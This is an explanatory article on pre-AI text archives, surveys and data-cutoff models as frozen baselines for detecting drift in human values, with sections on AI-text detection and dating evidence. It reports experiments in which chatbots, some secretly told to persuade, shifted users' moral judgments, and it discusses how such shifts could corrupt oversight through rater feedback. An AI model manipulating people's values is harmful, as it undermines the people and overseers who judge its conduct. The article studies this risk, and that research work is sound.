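# Pre-AI text archives and data-cutoff models as frozen reference points for human values

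## What is a frozen reference point for human values, and why would anyone want one?

A frozen reference point for human values is a record of what people judged good or acceptable, left unchanged after a set date so that anyone can compare later judgments with it. These records are mostly texts and survey answers from before generative AI was widely used. The usual dividing line is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A newer idea is to train a language model, the software behind such chatbots, only on material from before a chosen date, and then ask it questions roughly as one might ask a person of that time.

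People might want a frozen reference point for human values because developers rely on human judgment at nearly every step of keeping AI systems in check. Overseers rate a model's answers, write the rules for its conduct and decide whether new behaviour is acceptable. This process depends on their standards staying constant, or at least changing only for reasons unrelated to the system they are judging. But overseers now use AI themselves to draft, to argue with and to get second opinions. If that contact changes what they find acceptable, they will approve different conduct, and developers will train the next system on those approvals. That system will then influence the next round of overseers, even if nobody intends any of this.

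Colleagues may notice when one person's standards slip, but not when everyone's shift together. Suppose ten raters all marked down answers that flattered the user in 2022, and the same ten all let them pass by 2026. They would agree with each other as much as ever, so the usual check on rater quality would not reveal the change. Asking them whether they had changed would not help much either, because they would answer from their current standards. Detecting the change requires a fixed reference point outside the group.

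Value drift is a change over time in what people judge good or acceptable, whether or not the change is an improvement. Some drift would happen even without AI, as it did in every earlier century, and this is called background change. A frozen record can show that judgments have changed, but working out how much of the change AI caused is a separate and harder task.

The worry predates ChatGPT. Machine-learning systems do well on inputs like the ones in their training but can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, including inputs an adversary has found to fool them. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Even a well-behaved AI system that sincerely tries to find out what people want might turn up options they cannot resist, or arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. It might also give people so much power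 so quickly that their moral habits, which developed under other conditions, give more or less random answers. Dai thought that deliberate manipulation would be easier to carry out than to defend against, because an attacker can simply check whether the target has accepted the new value, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

Other researchers objected that people, unlike image classifiers, can stop and reason, so they might notice when a quick moral reaction is mistaken. Dai gave this some weight but replied that intuition and reasoning often go wrong in the same direction, as when someone argues their way to a conclusion they already wanted. A harder objection is that it is unclear what changed values could be wrong about. A classifier that labels a panda a gibbon has made a mistake because the animal is a panda. If human values are themselves the standard,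 there is no separate fact that could make them mistaken. A frozen record does not settle this, but it lets people establish that judgments moved, and how far, before they agree on whether the movement was bad.

### Does using AI move people's values?

By 2026 researchers had begun to test the worry on real users. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One concerned a better-paid job in another city and a partner who preferred to stay. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values after each piece of advice. Only the second dilemma involved AI, with 150 people discussing it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and the other 50 reading a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers named no values in their instructions to the chatbots and told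 them not to recommend a course of action.

The questionnaire, a standard one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble the people described in short portraits. The researchers corrected for some people's habit of marking everything high, then subtracted the average for portraits about social ties (tradition, security, care for others) from the average for portraits about personal interests (achievement, pleasure, independence). People who had talked with a chatbot shifted toward personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than people who had only read. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's scores differed to begin with. The three products shifted people in nearly the same direction. How much people liked or trusted their chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

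After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the gap between the groups was close to zero. Scores fell among the people who had talked with a chatbot, but roughly a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group, whose scores kept rising slowly. That group had also read AI text, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading, not how contact with AI compares with no contact. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and spending more time on a dilemma may shift scores by itself.

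A shift that fades within one sitting could still matter for oversight, even though it is not lasting drift. An overseer who consults a chatbot before each decision would make every decision in the shifted state, even if a questionnaire on a day without the chatbot found nothing unusual. Rahman and colleagues leave open whether repeated shifts add up over months or wear off as people get used to the tools.

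Chatbots have had longer-lasting effects when they were trying to change people's minds. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong use a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and four with a neutral one. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if a person had rated an act above the midpoint, and for severity if they had rated it below. Harsh ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the discussion and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had also given mild ratings to cases they discussed with the persuading chatbot, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the cases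 discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change.

In that design, the chatbot always pushed participants toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the change in ratings. They also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, since people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because someone may notice the persuasion and still like the chatbot.

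Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One argued from moral rules that nobody may break, and the other from whatever produces the most well-being overall. A group of 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning toward rules and 0.98 in their leaning toward consequences. At the follow-up, these gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, so most of the effect remained. The researchers take this as a sign that people had absorbed the principles. But the follow-up reused the same dilemmas, so people may instead have remembered their earlier conclusions about them. A second experiment by the same team supports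 the researchers' interpretation, because it found that the shifts carried over into opinions on public policy.

None of the three experiments followed people through months of everyday chatbot use, which is the situation overseers are in and the one that raises the worry. The change lasted two weeks when chatbots were instructed to persuade or to argue from one moral theory, and minutes when they behaved more like an ordinary assistant.

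Records of everyday use exist, but they show something slightly different. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, a language model read the conversations and graded each from none to severe on several measures, including the *potential* for distorted value judgment, where users hand moral questions over to the chatbot and its values could displace their own. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe on this measure. For a service with a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily.

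The researchers examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind. Typically the user asks for a verdict ("am I wrong"), often about a partner or relative, the chatbot confidently gives one, and the user seems to accept it. Users rarely pushed back. The team found no case in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted, but found distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading much into the absence of distorted value judgments, because their method detects harm only when the user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. It would miss people whose values had changed without their noticing.

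The same researchers found that users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average one. Developers use ratings like these to train AI systems, so if the pattern holds generally, at least one part of the feedback loop between systems and their overseers is operating.

### Three candidates for a baseline

A pre-AI archive is the simplest baseline, a collection of text, survey answers or recorded judgments that demonstrably predates the widespread use of generative AI. It holds what people actually wrote and answered, but researchers cannot use it to get answers to new questions. If nobody was surveyed in 2019 about whether a chatbot may impersonate a dead relative, the archive has no answer to compare with today's.

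A data-cutoff model, which is a language model trained only on material from before a chosen date, is an attempt to get around this. It can respond to any prompt, so a researcher can ask it the impersonation question directly. The model's answer is a reconstruction that nobody from 2019 actually gave. Both the archive and the model can serve as a frozen reference, provided that nobody alters them after the date on the label.

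The remaining candidate is an unexposed group of living people who do not use AI, kept as a comparison. They can answer new questions, ask what the questions mean, and change their minds for good reasons. Their values are not frozen, which is useful because people who live through the same years without AI will reflect background changes that a fixed record must miss. But it is doubtful how far they can escape AI's influence when their newspapers, doctors and friends use it. In 2018, Dai considered isolation as a defence against manipulation, but recognised that to be safe a person would also have to cut off other humans, since any of them might be passing on what an AI had told them. Dai also recognised that someone so isolated would stop developing morally.

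### What a language model takes from its training text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its internal numbers start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds it a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Formally, the program tries to minimise the sum of −log *p*(next token | all previous tokens) over the whole collection. After enough passages, the model continues sentences much as its sources would have. Given the opening "A wife who leaves her husband is", a model trained on Victorian sermons should favour different words from one trained on magazines of the 1990s. Differences like this are the basis for the hope that a model can preserve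 the judgment of a period.

A model's cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no material. Every model has one, and commercial developers let it move forward with each release. The builders of a data-cutoff model choose the date deliberately and try to enforce it. Those with old cutoffs are also called vintage, historical or time-locked models. If later material gets into the training data anyway, which is called temporal leakage, the stated cutoff is wrong to that extent.

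A model fresh from this process is a base model, which only continues text. If asked whether it is wrong to lie to a dying man, it may reply with three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training teaches it to answer. In the usual method, as outlined by Sharma and colleagues, people compare candidate answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. Many developers now add artificial training examples generated from a written code of conduct. This matters for a frozen reference because the preferences and the code come from the present. A model pretrained only on text from 1930 or earlier may still answer with some of the manners and scruples of the people who taught it to answer.

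### The comparison with steel

Within a month of ChatGPT's release, people on the web were comparing text written before it to low-background steel, and the comparison is still used. It comes from the measurement of faint radiation. Steel is not naturally radioactive, but much of the steel made after the first nuclear explosion in 1945 contains traces of cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt. Near a sensitive detector, radiation from those traces obscures the faint radiation being measured.

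The cobalt-60 in steel came from several sources, not only the bomb-test fallout that people usually blame, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. From the 1950s on, ironworks also put small pellets of cobalt-60 in the brick lining of their blast furnaces. As the lining wore away, the pellets fell into the molten iron, and operators could tell that the wall was getting thin because the radiation reading outside the furnace dropped. Lost medical and industrial radiation sources entered furnaces with scrap metal, and steel near a neutron source could itself become radioactive. Radioactive caesium leaves the molten metal with the dust and radium leaves with the slag, but cobalt behaves so much like iron that ordinary steelmaking does not remove it. Recycling then spread traces of it through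 most of the world's steel supply.

Older steel had none of this, so laboratories sought it out. *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* (Lynch, 2007) describes rooms at US Department of Energy sites where technicians measure tiny amounts of radioactive material inside people's bodies, shielded by walls of steel from before the Second World War. The University of Göttingen's *Iron shielding made of the hull plating of a battleship* describes a gamma-ray detector behind iron plates 20 centimetres thick, cut from a First World War warship.

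Demand for the old metal then fell. In 1963 the main nuclear powers signed a treaty that ended most testing in the open air. Artificial background radiation peaked that year at 0.11 millisieverts a year above a natural level of 2.4, and by 2008 it had fallen to 0.005. Cobalt-60 also loses half its activity every 5.3 years, so only about one part in 3,800 of the fallout cobalt in the air in 1963 is left. Sandia National Laboratories no longer counts fallout as a significant source of radiation. New steel is now clean enough for most instruments, and only the most sensitive ones still need the old metal.

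The comparison fits pre-AI text in some ways. Material from before a certain date differs in a known way from material after it. The stock is also finite, because nobody can go back to build another ship in 1912 or run another opinion poll in 2021. Recycling has a counterpart too, since developers train models on web text that includes AI writing, and those models' output goes back onto the web.

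The word "contamination" fits steel better than it fits values. Steel has one impurity that matters here, radioactive material such as cobalt-60. A detector can measure it in becquerels per gram, and everyone agrees that the right amount is zero. Human values had no agreed pure state before AI. Television, advertising and algorithmically sorted social media feeds had already shaped the opinions of 2021, and influences that few people today would want back had shaped those of 1912. Nor is every effect of AI on judgment clearly harmful. Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many people would call an improvement.

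The old steel also shields the detector from stray radiation rather than serving as a standard for other steel, whereas people would compare themselves with a pre-AI archive. The comparison would therefore be affected by the archive's defects, including who wrote it, who was left out, and what nobody thought to ask.

Steel also recovered, because governments stopped the nuclear tests and most of the remaining radioactivity decayed. But AI writing does not decay, and no treaty limits its production. Each year adds more of it, along with more writing by people who work with AI every day, while the supply of text dated to before 2022 can only shrink as websites close and files are lost.

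## Which archives exist, and can their dates be trusted?

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, John Graham-Cumming registered a web domain and began listing sources of data compiled before AI content spread. He was then chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, according to The Register (2025). The catalogue, called Low-background Steel after the metal, mostly links to collections that others keep, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, the books of Project Gutenberg, and a snapshot of open-source code that GitHub stored in a disused Arctic coal mine in 2020.

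The table lists the main large text collections from which researchers could make a frozen reference, though nobody built them to record moral judgment. Its figures for Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies the public web, come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

| Holding | Contents | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia dump of August 2022 | English articles as they stood that month | About 6.5 million articles | Ends August 2022 |
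| Common Crawl | Separate snapshots of public web pages | 2.74 billion page captures per snapshot, on average, since 2019 | Runs from 2008; 35 of the snapshots since 2019 predate ChatGPT |
| Internet Archive's Wayback Machine | Repeated captures of individual web pages | More than a trillion captures by late 2025 | Runs from 1996; each capture has its own date |
| Project Gutenberg | Books, mostly out of copyright | More than 75,000 books | Mostly written before 1930; volunteers still add and correct files |
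| Harvard's Institutional Books | Scanned library books, out of copyright | 983,004 volumes, about 242 billion tokens | Mostly 19th and early 20th century; released 2025 |

The books are easy to date from their title pages, but the digital files are much newer than the text they contain. Harvard's release includes both the raw output of the text-recognition software and a cleaned-up version. If someone now uses a language model to correct misread letters in old scans, the model may also modernise the wording, so a careful archive would keep the page images and the earliest transcription. The books' age is a larger drawback, because a check on today's overseers needs text from shortly before the cutoff to minimise the background change between that text and the present. Most text from that period comes from the web, where dates are harder to establish.

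The wordfreq database, a widely used record of how often people use each word in many languages, has data up to 2021 and is no longer updated. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated* (2024), its maintainer, Robyn Speer, doubted that anyone had "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". Speer's example was "delve", a word ChatGPT used so much that its overall frequency rose about tenfold. Speer also stopped because X, formerly Twitter, had closed its data feed and Reddit had begun selling archives it used to give away. Speer no longer wanted to collect text in bulk either, because people now reasonably suspect anyone who does so of training an AI system.

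### How much new writing involves AI?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of the web pages a crawler could reach contained AI-written or AI-edited text (95% interval: 22.9 to 24.4%). The share was close to zero before 2022 and has lately been growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The team sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of text from language models.

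Detectors make two kinds of mistake, so the team had to correct the raw counts. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be wrong, and misses on collections of text known to be AI-written. In its simplest form the correction is

true share = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *r* is the share of pages flagged, *f* is the share of human pages flagged by mistake, and *s* is the share of AI pages that the detector catches. The researchers used a more elaborate version in which the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site.

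Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found much less AI text. They flagged 10% of English pages in the July 2026 snapshot, while Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages a month later at 32.8%. The threefold gap is surprising because both teams sampled Common Crawl and used Pangram's open detector. Bestvater and colleagues used a stricter setting, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, against 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the other study, so it probably misses more AI text too. Their 10% is also a raw share, not corrected for detector errors. But if their setting caught the same 72% or so of fully AI-written English text that Visokay and colleagues measured for theirs, the correction would raise it only to about 13%. Most of the gap is therefore still unexplained, and the rise in AI text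 is better established than its current share.

New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes older pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the oldest Internet Archive copy of each page in their sample and classified about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues, in a study published by Pew Research Center, also found 35% among pages in the July 2026 snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release. The match is partly coincidence, since the Pew figure averages over more than three years of pages. The Pew figure also covers only dated pages, and Pew notes that just 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. The search-marketing company Ahrefs found at least some AI content in 74% of 900,000 new pages in 2025, a result cited in *DeGenTWeb*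 (2026).

About 9% of American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025 were at least partly AI-generated, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed. An outside test had found that the detector wrongly flags 0.08% of human text, which would account for only about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles. But a rival detector flagged only 78% of a sample of those articles, and some of the researchers work at Pangram. Opinion pieces matter most for a record of values, and at three national newspapers 4.5% of them were flagged, compared with 0.7% of news articles.

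Scientific papers have changed fastest. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that AI helped write or edit 77% of biomedical papers in 2025, and 89% in December alone. The estimate comes from tracking 379 words that language models use unusually often, such as "delves" and "potential", through nearly 1.2 million papers, without using a detector. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. Call the observed share *q* and the expected share *p*. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) of the abstracts must have had AI help. For "these", that is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. With a large enough set of such words, almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them, so the minimum comes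 close to the true share.

Estimates of AI use in scientific writing depend on knowing how scientists would have written without AI, so they already use pre-AI text as a frozen reference for style. The same difficulties will recur with values. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026 were AI-assisted. But the words it uses as markers of AI had been getting more common since before 2020, and the estimate assumes that this background change continued at the same pace. If it had stopped in 2020, the 2025 figure could be as much as 26 points higher. Estimates also vary greatly with the field or method. A classifier in *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) flagged only 18.8% of civil engineering abstracts from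 2025, while Holzwarth and colleagues put the share for biomedical abstracts at 53%.

### Why not filter out the AI text?

Even if detectors can estimate the AI share of a large collection, they cannot clean an archive from 2026 well enough for it to serve as well as one from 2021. An estimate of the share can correct for detection errors on average, but cleaning requires the right decision about each page.

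Of a million English pages from August 2026, about 328,000 would contain AI text, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. A detector that catches 72% of these would remove about 236,000 and leave 92,000. With a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, it would also discard about 30,000 pages written by people. About one in eight of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. In a set of non-English samples, the open detector caught only 36% of AI text, and it wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mix English with another language. Filtering with it would leave most of the AI text in many languages and discard more than a quarter of what bilingual communities wrote, which would bias any record of their values.

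A stricter or better detector would change these numbers, but even good detectors disagree about individual texts. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and according to Visokay and colleagues, nobody has reached a conclusion. Current detectors can't classify very short texts, including most social media posts.

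Even a perfect detector would leave in text by people whose writing or opinions had changed through contact with AI. Holzwarth and colleagues point to evidence that some people have begun to use words typical of AI models in speech, while others avoid those words on purpose. An essay written without help in 2026 may still contain arguments the writer first met in a chatbot's answer. A detector would correctly label it human-written, but it would not belong in a pre-AI archive. Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures that certify human origin. Signatures may help readers of future text, but they can't rule out AI's influence on the writer either, and someone can also copy out a chatbot's answer by hand and sign it.

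### Where to put the cutoff

Language models were producing readable text well before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and GPT-3 in June 2020, at first only to approved users. It dropped the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021 and released the improved GPT-3.5 series in 2022.

A cutoff before GPT-2 gives the strongest assurance, but it loses almost four years of text, including nearly everything people wrote about lockdowns and vaccine mandates. An earlier cutoff also leaves more time for background change. A cutoff just before GPT-3 recovers the first months of the pandemic but lets in some GPT-2 output. Much of that output is easy to remove because its makers labelled it, as with a Reddit forum, opened in 2019, where GPT-2 bots interacted only with one another.

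A cutoff at ChatGPT's release includes the most recent text, but also more than two years of GPT-3 output, much of it unlabelled marketing copy. Some of that output expressed opinions, such as an essay on why people need not fear robots, which *The Guardian* printed in September 2020 with a note explaining how editors had put it together.

Visokay and colleagues treat the amount of AI-generated text before 2022 as negligible because few people used the early models. As a check, they ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 pages from that period, and it flagged two. But when Dolezal and colleagues tested an earlier version of that detector, it failed to recognise text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two OpenAI base models of the same kind as the original GPT-3. If the newer version has the same weakness, it would classify GPT-3's output as human. Another detector, Binoculars,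 did recognise text from those models, but it performed little better than chance on the web pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample. The claim that the web contained almost no AI-generated text before 2022 therefore rests mainly on how few people had access to the models.

For most purposes, the end of 2021 looks like the best default cutoff. It excludes eleven months of text that a cutoff at ChatGPT's release would include, but it also keeps out text from the GPT-3.5 series. Archive builders don't have to commit to one cutoff if they store a date with every item. Researchers can then repeat a comparison with text up to 2018, 2021 and November 2022. If an apparent change in values shows up with only one of these cutoffs, it is more likely due to the choice of text than to AI.

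An earlier cutoff does not produce text free of machine influence. In a Hacker News thread about *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, the user voytec complained that people had been writing for Google's ranking system long before language models, with repeated keywords and one-sentence paragraphs. Recommender systems rewarded posts that spread quickly, and bots took part in political arguments. Machine translation is a particular problem for a record of values, because much of the older web in less common languages consists of automatic translations. A researcher who treated those pages as evidence of local opinion might be studying the views of English-language marketers.

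### Proving that a text existed by a certain date

To show that a text predates AI, researchers only need to know that it existed by some date, not when someone wrote it. This is called an existence bound, and it requires evidence from someone other than the text's owner. Web crawls provide that evidence because Common Crawl and the Internet Archive record the address, the time and a hash of the content when they copy a page.

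A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound method nobody can construct another file that matches. Suppose an archive had published a file's hash in 2021 somewhere it could not later alter, such as a printed newspaper or a public blockchain. Anyone with the file today can recalculate the hash, and if the two match, the file existed in 2021. Timestamping services offer a similar guarantee by signing a hash together with the time, but users must trust the service's clock and signing key.

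One published hash can cover a whole collection. The archive hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value remains. To show later that a particular file was among a billion, it needs to supply only about 30 of the intermediate hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

But a hash calculated today from a file labelled 2021 shows only that the file exists today. Proof of an old text's date has to come from hashes recorded at the time, or from copies that left the archive's control before AI writing spread. Such copies exist because universities and companies downloaded Wikipedia dumps and Common Crawl snapshots for their own research. If several of them still match exactly, a forger would have had to alter them all.

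A public dataset of scientific papers, compiled as low-background text, applies this reasoning to each item. Every entry has an existence bound, a count of the independent organisations ("operators") whose records support that bound, and an estimated probability that a person wrote the text. For one mathematics paper on drawing networks, the bound is 28 February 2019. That date rests on one operator, the paper repository arXiv, and the entry includes a warning that anyone who compromised arXiv's records could change it.

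That bound is later than it needs to be. Repository numbers include the month of submission, and this paper's number gives August 2017. Many other papers from 2017 and 2018 have bounds of 27 or 28 February 2019, so the dates probably come from a bulk update of the catalogue. A late bound does no harm when it falls in 2019, years before ChatGPT. But a paper posted in October 2022 whose record changed in 2024 would be excluded from a pre-ChatGPT archive unless someone retrieved the original version. The journal's identifier for the network paper includes the date May 2018, which may provide further evidence. It would support the bound only if the journal published the same text, and authors often revise a paper between the repository and journal versions.

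The entry gives a 99.4% probability of human authorship, with an interval from 84.9% to 99.6%. This estimate seems to come from the date and an assumed curve for how common machine text was at the time (about 0.5% in early 2019), not from examining the writing. A different curve would give a different probability from the same evidence, but it would not change the existence bound.

### Backdated pages, later edits and lost copies

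The date printed on a web page is weak evidence of when its text was written, because common publishing software lets an owner give a new post any date. A page from 2015 may also still show its original date even if its owner had a chatbot rewrite it in 2024. An archive should therefore take its text from an old capture, never from the live page. The capture's stored page file is safer to use than the page the Wayback Machine displays, because the displayed page may load images and scripts from copies made at other times.

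Relying on capture dates also excludes some pages written before the cutoff. If someone wrote a page in 2016 but no crawler reached it until 2024, the page can only be dated to 2024 or earlier, and the archive leaves it out. This happens more often to obscure sites than to popular ones, so strict dating helps keep out later text but tilts the archive toward well-known voices.

Archives are losing access to some sites. In August 2025 Reddit began blocking the Wayback Machine from most of its pages because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive, and *The New York Times* later blocked the archive's crawler too. Earlier captures remain, but the blocks make it harder to compare older text with newer text. If the text from 2021 includes a forum and the text from 2026 does not, an apparent change in values may only show that the forum's members are missing. Researchers would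 have to restrict both samples to sites they can still collect.

The Internet Archive may also remove old captures when a site's owner asks. Attackers knocked its services offline for days in October 2024. That same year, publishers won on appeal in their lawsuit over its lending of scanned books, and it had already withdrawn about 500,000 titles. Common Crawl's snapshots and the Wikipedia dumps are easier to protect because anyone can download them whole. Several institutions in different countries could each keep a full copy and publish its hashes. Doing this early would leave less time for anyone to alter the files beforehand.

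## Whose judgment do the archives record?

A reliable date shows when someone made a judgment, but a frozen reference point also depends on who that person was. If the people in a 2021 archive differ from today's overseers in age, class or language, their judgments will differ too, even if nobody's values have changed.

Archives hold judgments in three forms. In general text, such as novels, news and forum posts, writers mostly leave their values implied. In surveys, a sample of people answer fixed questions. In verdict collections, people say who was in the wrong, or what should happen, in a case someone has described to them.

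### Reading values out of general text

General text directly shows only which words appeared, where, and how often, so values have to be inferred from it. The sentence "A wife should obey her husband" may be the writer's conviction, a villain's line or a joke, and a program that counts phrases treats all three alike.

Ash, Stammbach and Tobia (2023), in *What is (and was) a person?*, went well beyond counting phrases. They wanted to know which beings American writers had treated as having minds over the past 200 years. They separated agency (planning, deciding) from experience (feeling pain, hunger or joy), because philosophers often connect agency with moral duties and experience with moral protection. Their method uses word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The researchers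 averaged the vectors of twenty words such as "decide" and "plan" to get an agency vector **a**. The agency score of anything with the vector **e** is the cosine of the angle between the two:

score = (**e** · **a**) / (‖**e**‖ ‖**a**‖).

They built an experience score in the same way and calculated both scores for every decade from the 1820s to the 2010s. Writers in the early 1800s gave men more agency than women. That gap later closed, but writers still describe women in terms of experience more than they do men. Experience scores for domesticated animals rose relative to those for wild animals, especially after the animal rights movement grew in the 1980s.

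Ash and colleagues checked their method by asking survey respondents to judge the same beings, and the two rankings agreed. But the respondents were alive in the 2020s, and nobody can survey the readers of 1850, so the check supports the older scores only if the link between wording and attitude has stayed much the same. Devereaux (2026) warns in *Success Without Measure* that the procedures used to make old texts scoreable also determine what counts as evidence that the scoring worked. The survey partly avoids this problem because it is independent of the texts, but only for the present day. An archive from 2021 is easier to validate than one from 1850 because researchers can check it against surveys from the same year.

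Text may also have an advantage over surveys. Ash and colleagues note that respondents may feel pressure to give acceptable answers, for instance about the equality of women, while habits of wording across millions of sentences are harder to fake.

### Surveys and the people they missed

A survey directly records how certain people answered one wording of a question at one time. Researchers must infer what the rest of the population thought, and the accuracy of that inference depends on how the pollsters chose their respondents.

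American pollsters conducted over 400 national surveys between 1936 and 1945. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s* (Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, 2011) explains that interviewers had to fill quotas, such as a certain number of women, but otherwise largely picked whom they liked. George Gallup wanted to predict elections, so he set quotas by how many votes each group usually cast, which deliberately underrepresented some groups. A Gallup poll of December 1940 included 33% women, 3% African Americans and 12% Southerners, compared with 50%, 9% and 25% in the census. Other distortions were accidental. Interviewers preferred safe neighbourhoods and approachable people, and almost 30% of a typical Gallup sample had been to college, compared with about 11% of the population.

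Berinsky and colleagues corrected for this with weights. In the simplest case, each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the December 1940 poll, every woman would count 0.50 / 0.33 ≈ 1.5 times and every man 0.50 / 0.67 ≈ 0.75 times. If 40% of the women and 60% of the men had supported some policy, the raw result would be 53% and the weighted result would be 50%. The researchers used finer groups that combined sex, region and, where the polls had recorded them, education and race.

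Weighting raised the estimated share of Democrats by 4 points on average, because the polls had missed many Southerners, who mostly voted Democratic. It hardly changed estimated support for the military draft, because the polls had too few Southerners, who tended to favour intervention, and too few women, who tended to oppose it, and these errors cancelled out. In both cases the weighted and unweighted results rose and fell together over time. This is encouraging for measuring drift, since a skewed sample can still show a change correctly if the skew stays constant. But weighting cannot show whether the few Black Americans whom Gallup's interviewers reached held the same views as the many they missed.

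The General Social Survey, run in the United States by the research organisation NORC since 1972, has a much better sample. NORC has chosen households at random since the late 1970s, and it repeats many questions word for word. On one of these questions, the share of respondents who said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong fell from about seven in ten in 1973 to about a third in 2018. This large background change happened entirely before ChatGPT. However, NORC interviewed only in English until 2006, and the survey leaves out people in prisons and nursing homes. During the pandemic, NORC also moved most interviews from people's homes to the web, and people sometimes answer moral questions differently when no interviewer is present.

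The World Values Survey has put similar questions to national samples in dozens of countries since 1981. Respondents rate from 1 to 10 how far acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The survey is the best guard against mistaking American opinion for human opinion. Comparing countries, though, requires assuming that a translated question means the same thing everywhere and that people in each country use the ends of the scale equally readily. Comparing one country with itself at a later date requires fewer assumptions.

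### Verdicts on described cases

Overseers mostly judge particular cases, so collections of verdicts resemble their work more closely than answers to general questions do.

The largest collection is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose whom it should kill, in 13 scenarios per session. In 2018, Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences are easy to measure, but it is much harder to say whom they represent, because the visitors selected themselves. Just under half a million filled in an optional questionnaire, and most of those were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

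The format also shaped the answers. Visitors had to pick a victim and could not ask the car to ignore age or sex. When the psychologists Bigman and Gray offered people that option in 2020, most took it. Tens of millions of answers make the estimates very precise, but they measure a forced choice that many people would have rejected.

Scruples (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi) contains 32,000 accounts of real conflicts that people posted on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, with about 625,000 judgments from commenters on who was in the wrong. It records how commenters split on each case, which matters for measuring drift because a move from 90% to 60% blame would leave the majority verdict unchanged. But commenters heard only one side of each story and could read earlier comments before they voted, so their agreement may partly reflect the forum's habits.

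Ratings of chatbot answers come closest to what overseers do, and some predate ChatGPT. In 2022 Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. These raters had been exposed to AI, and the replies came from much weaker systems. Even so, the ratings record what people accepted from chatbots before hundreds of millions of others began using them.

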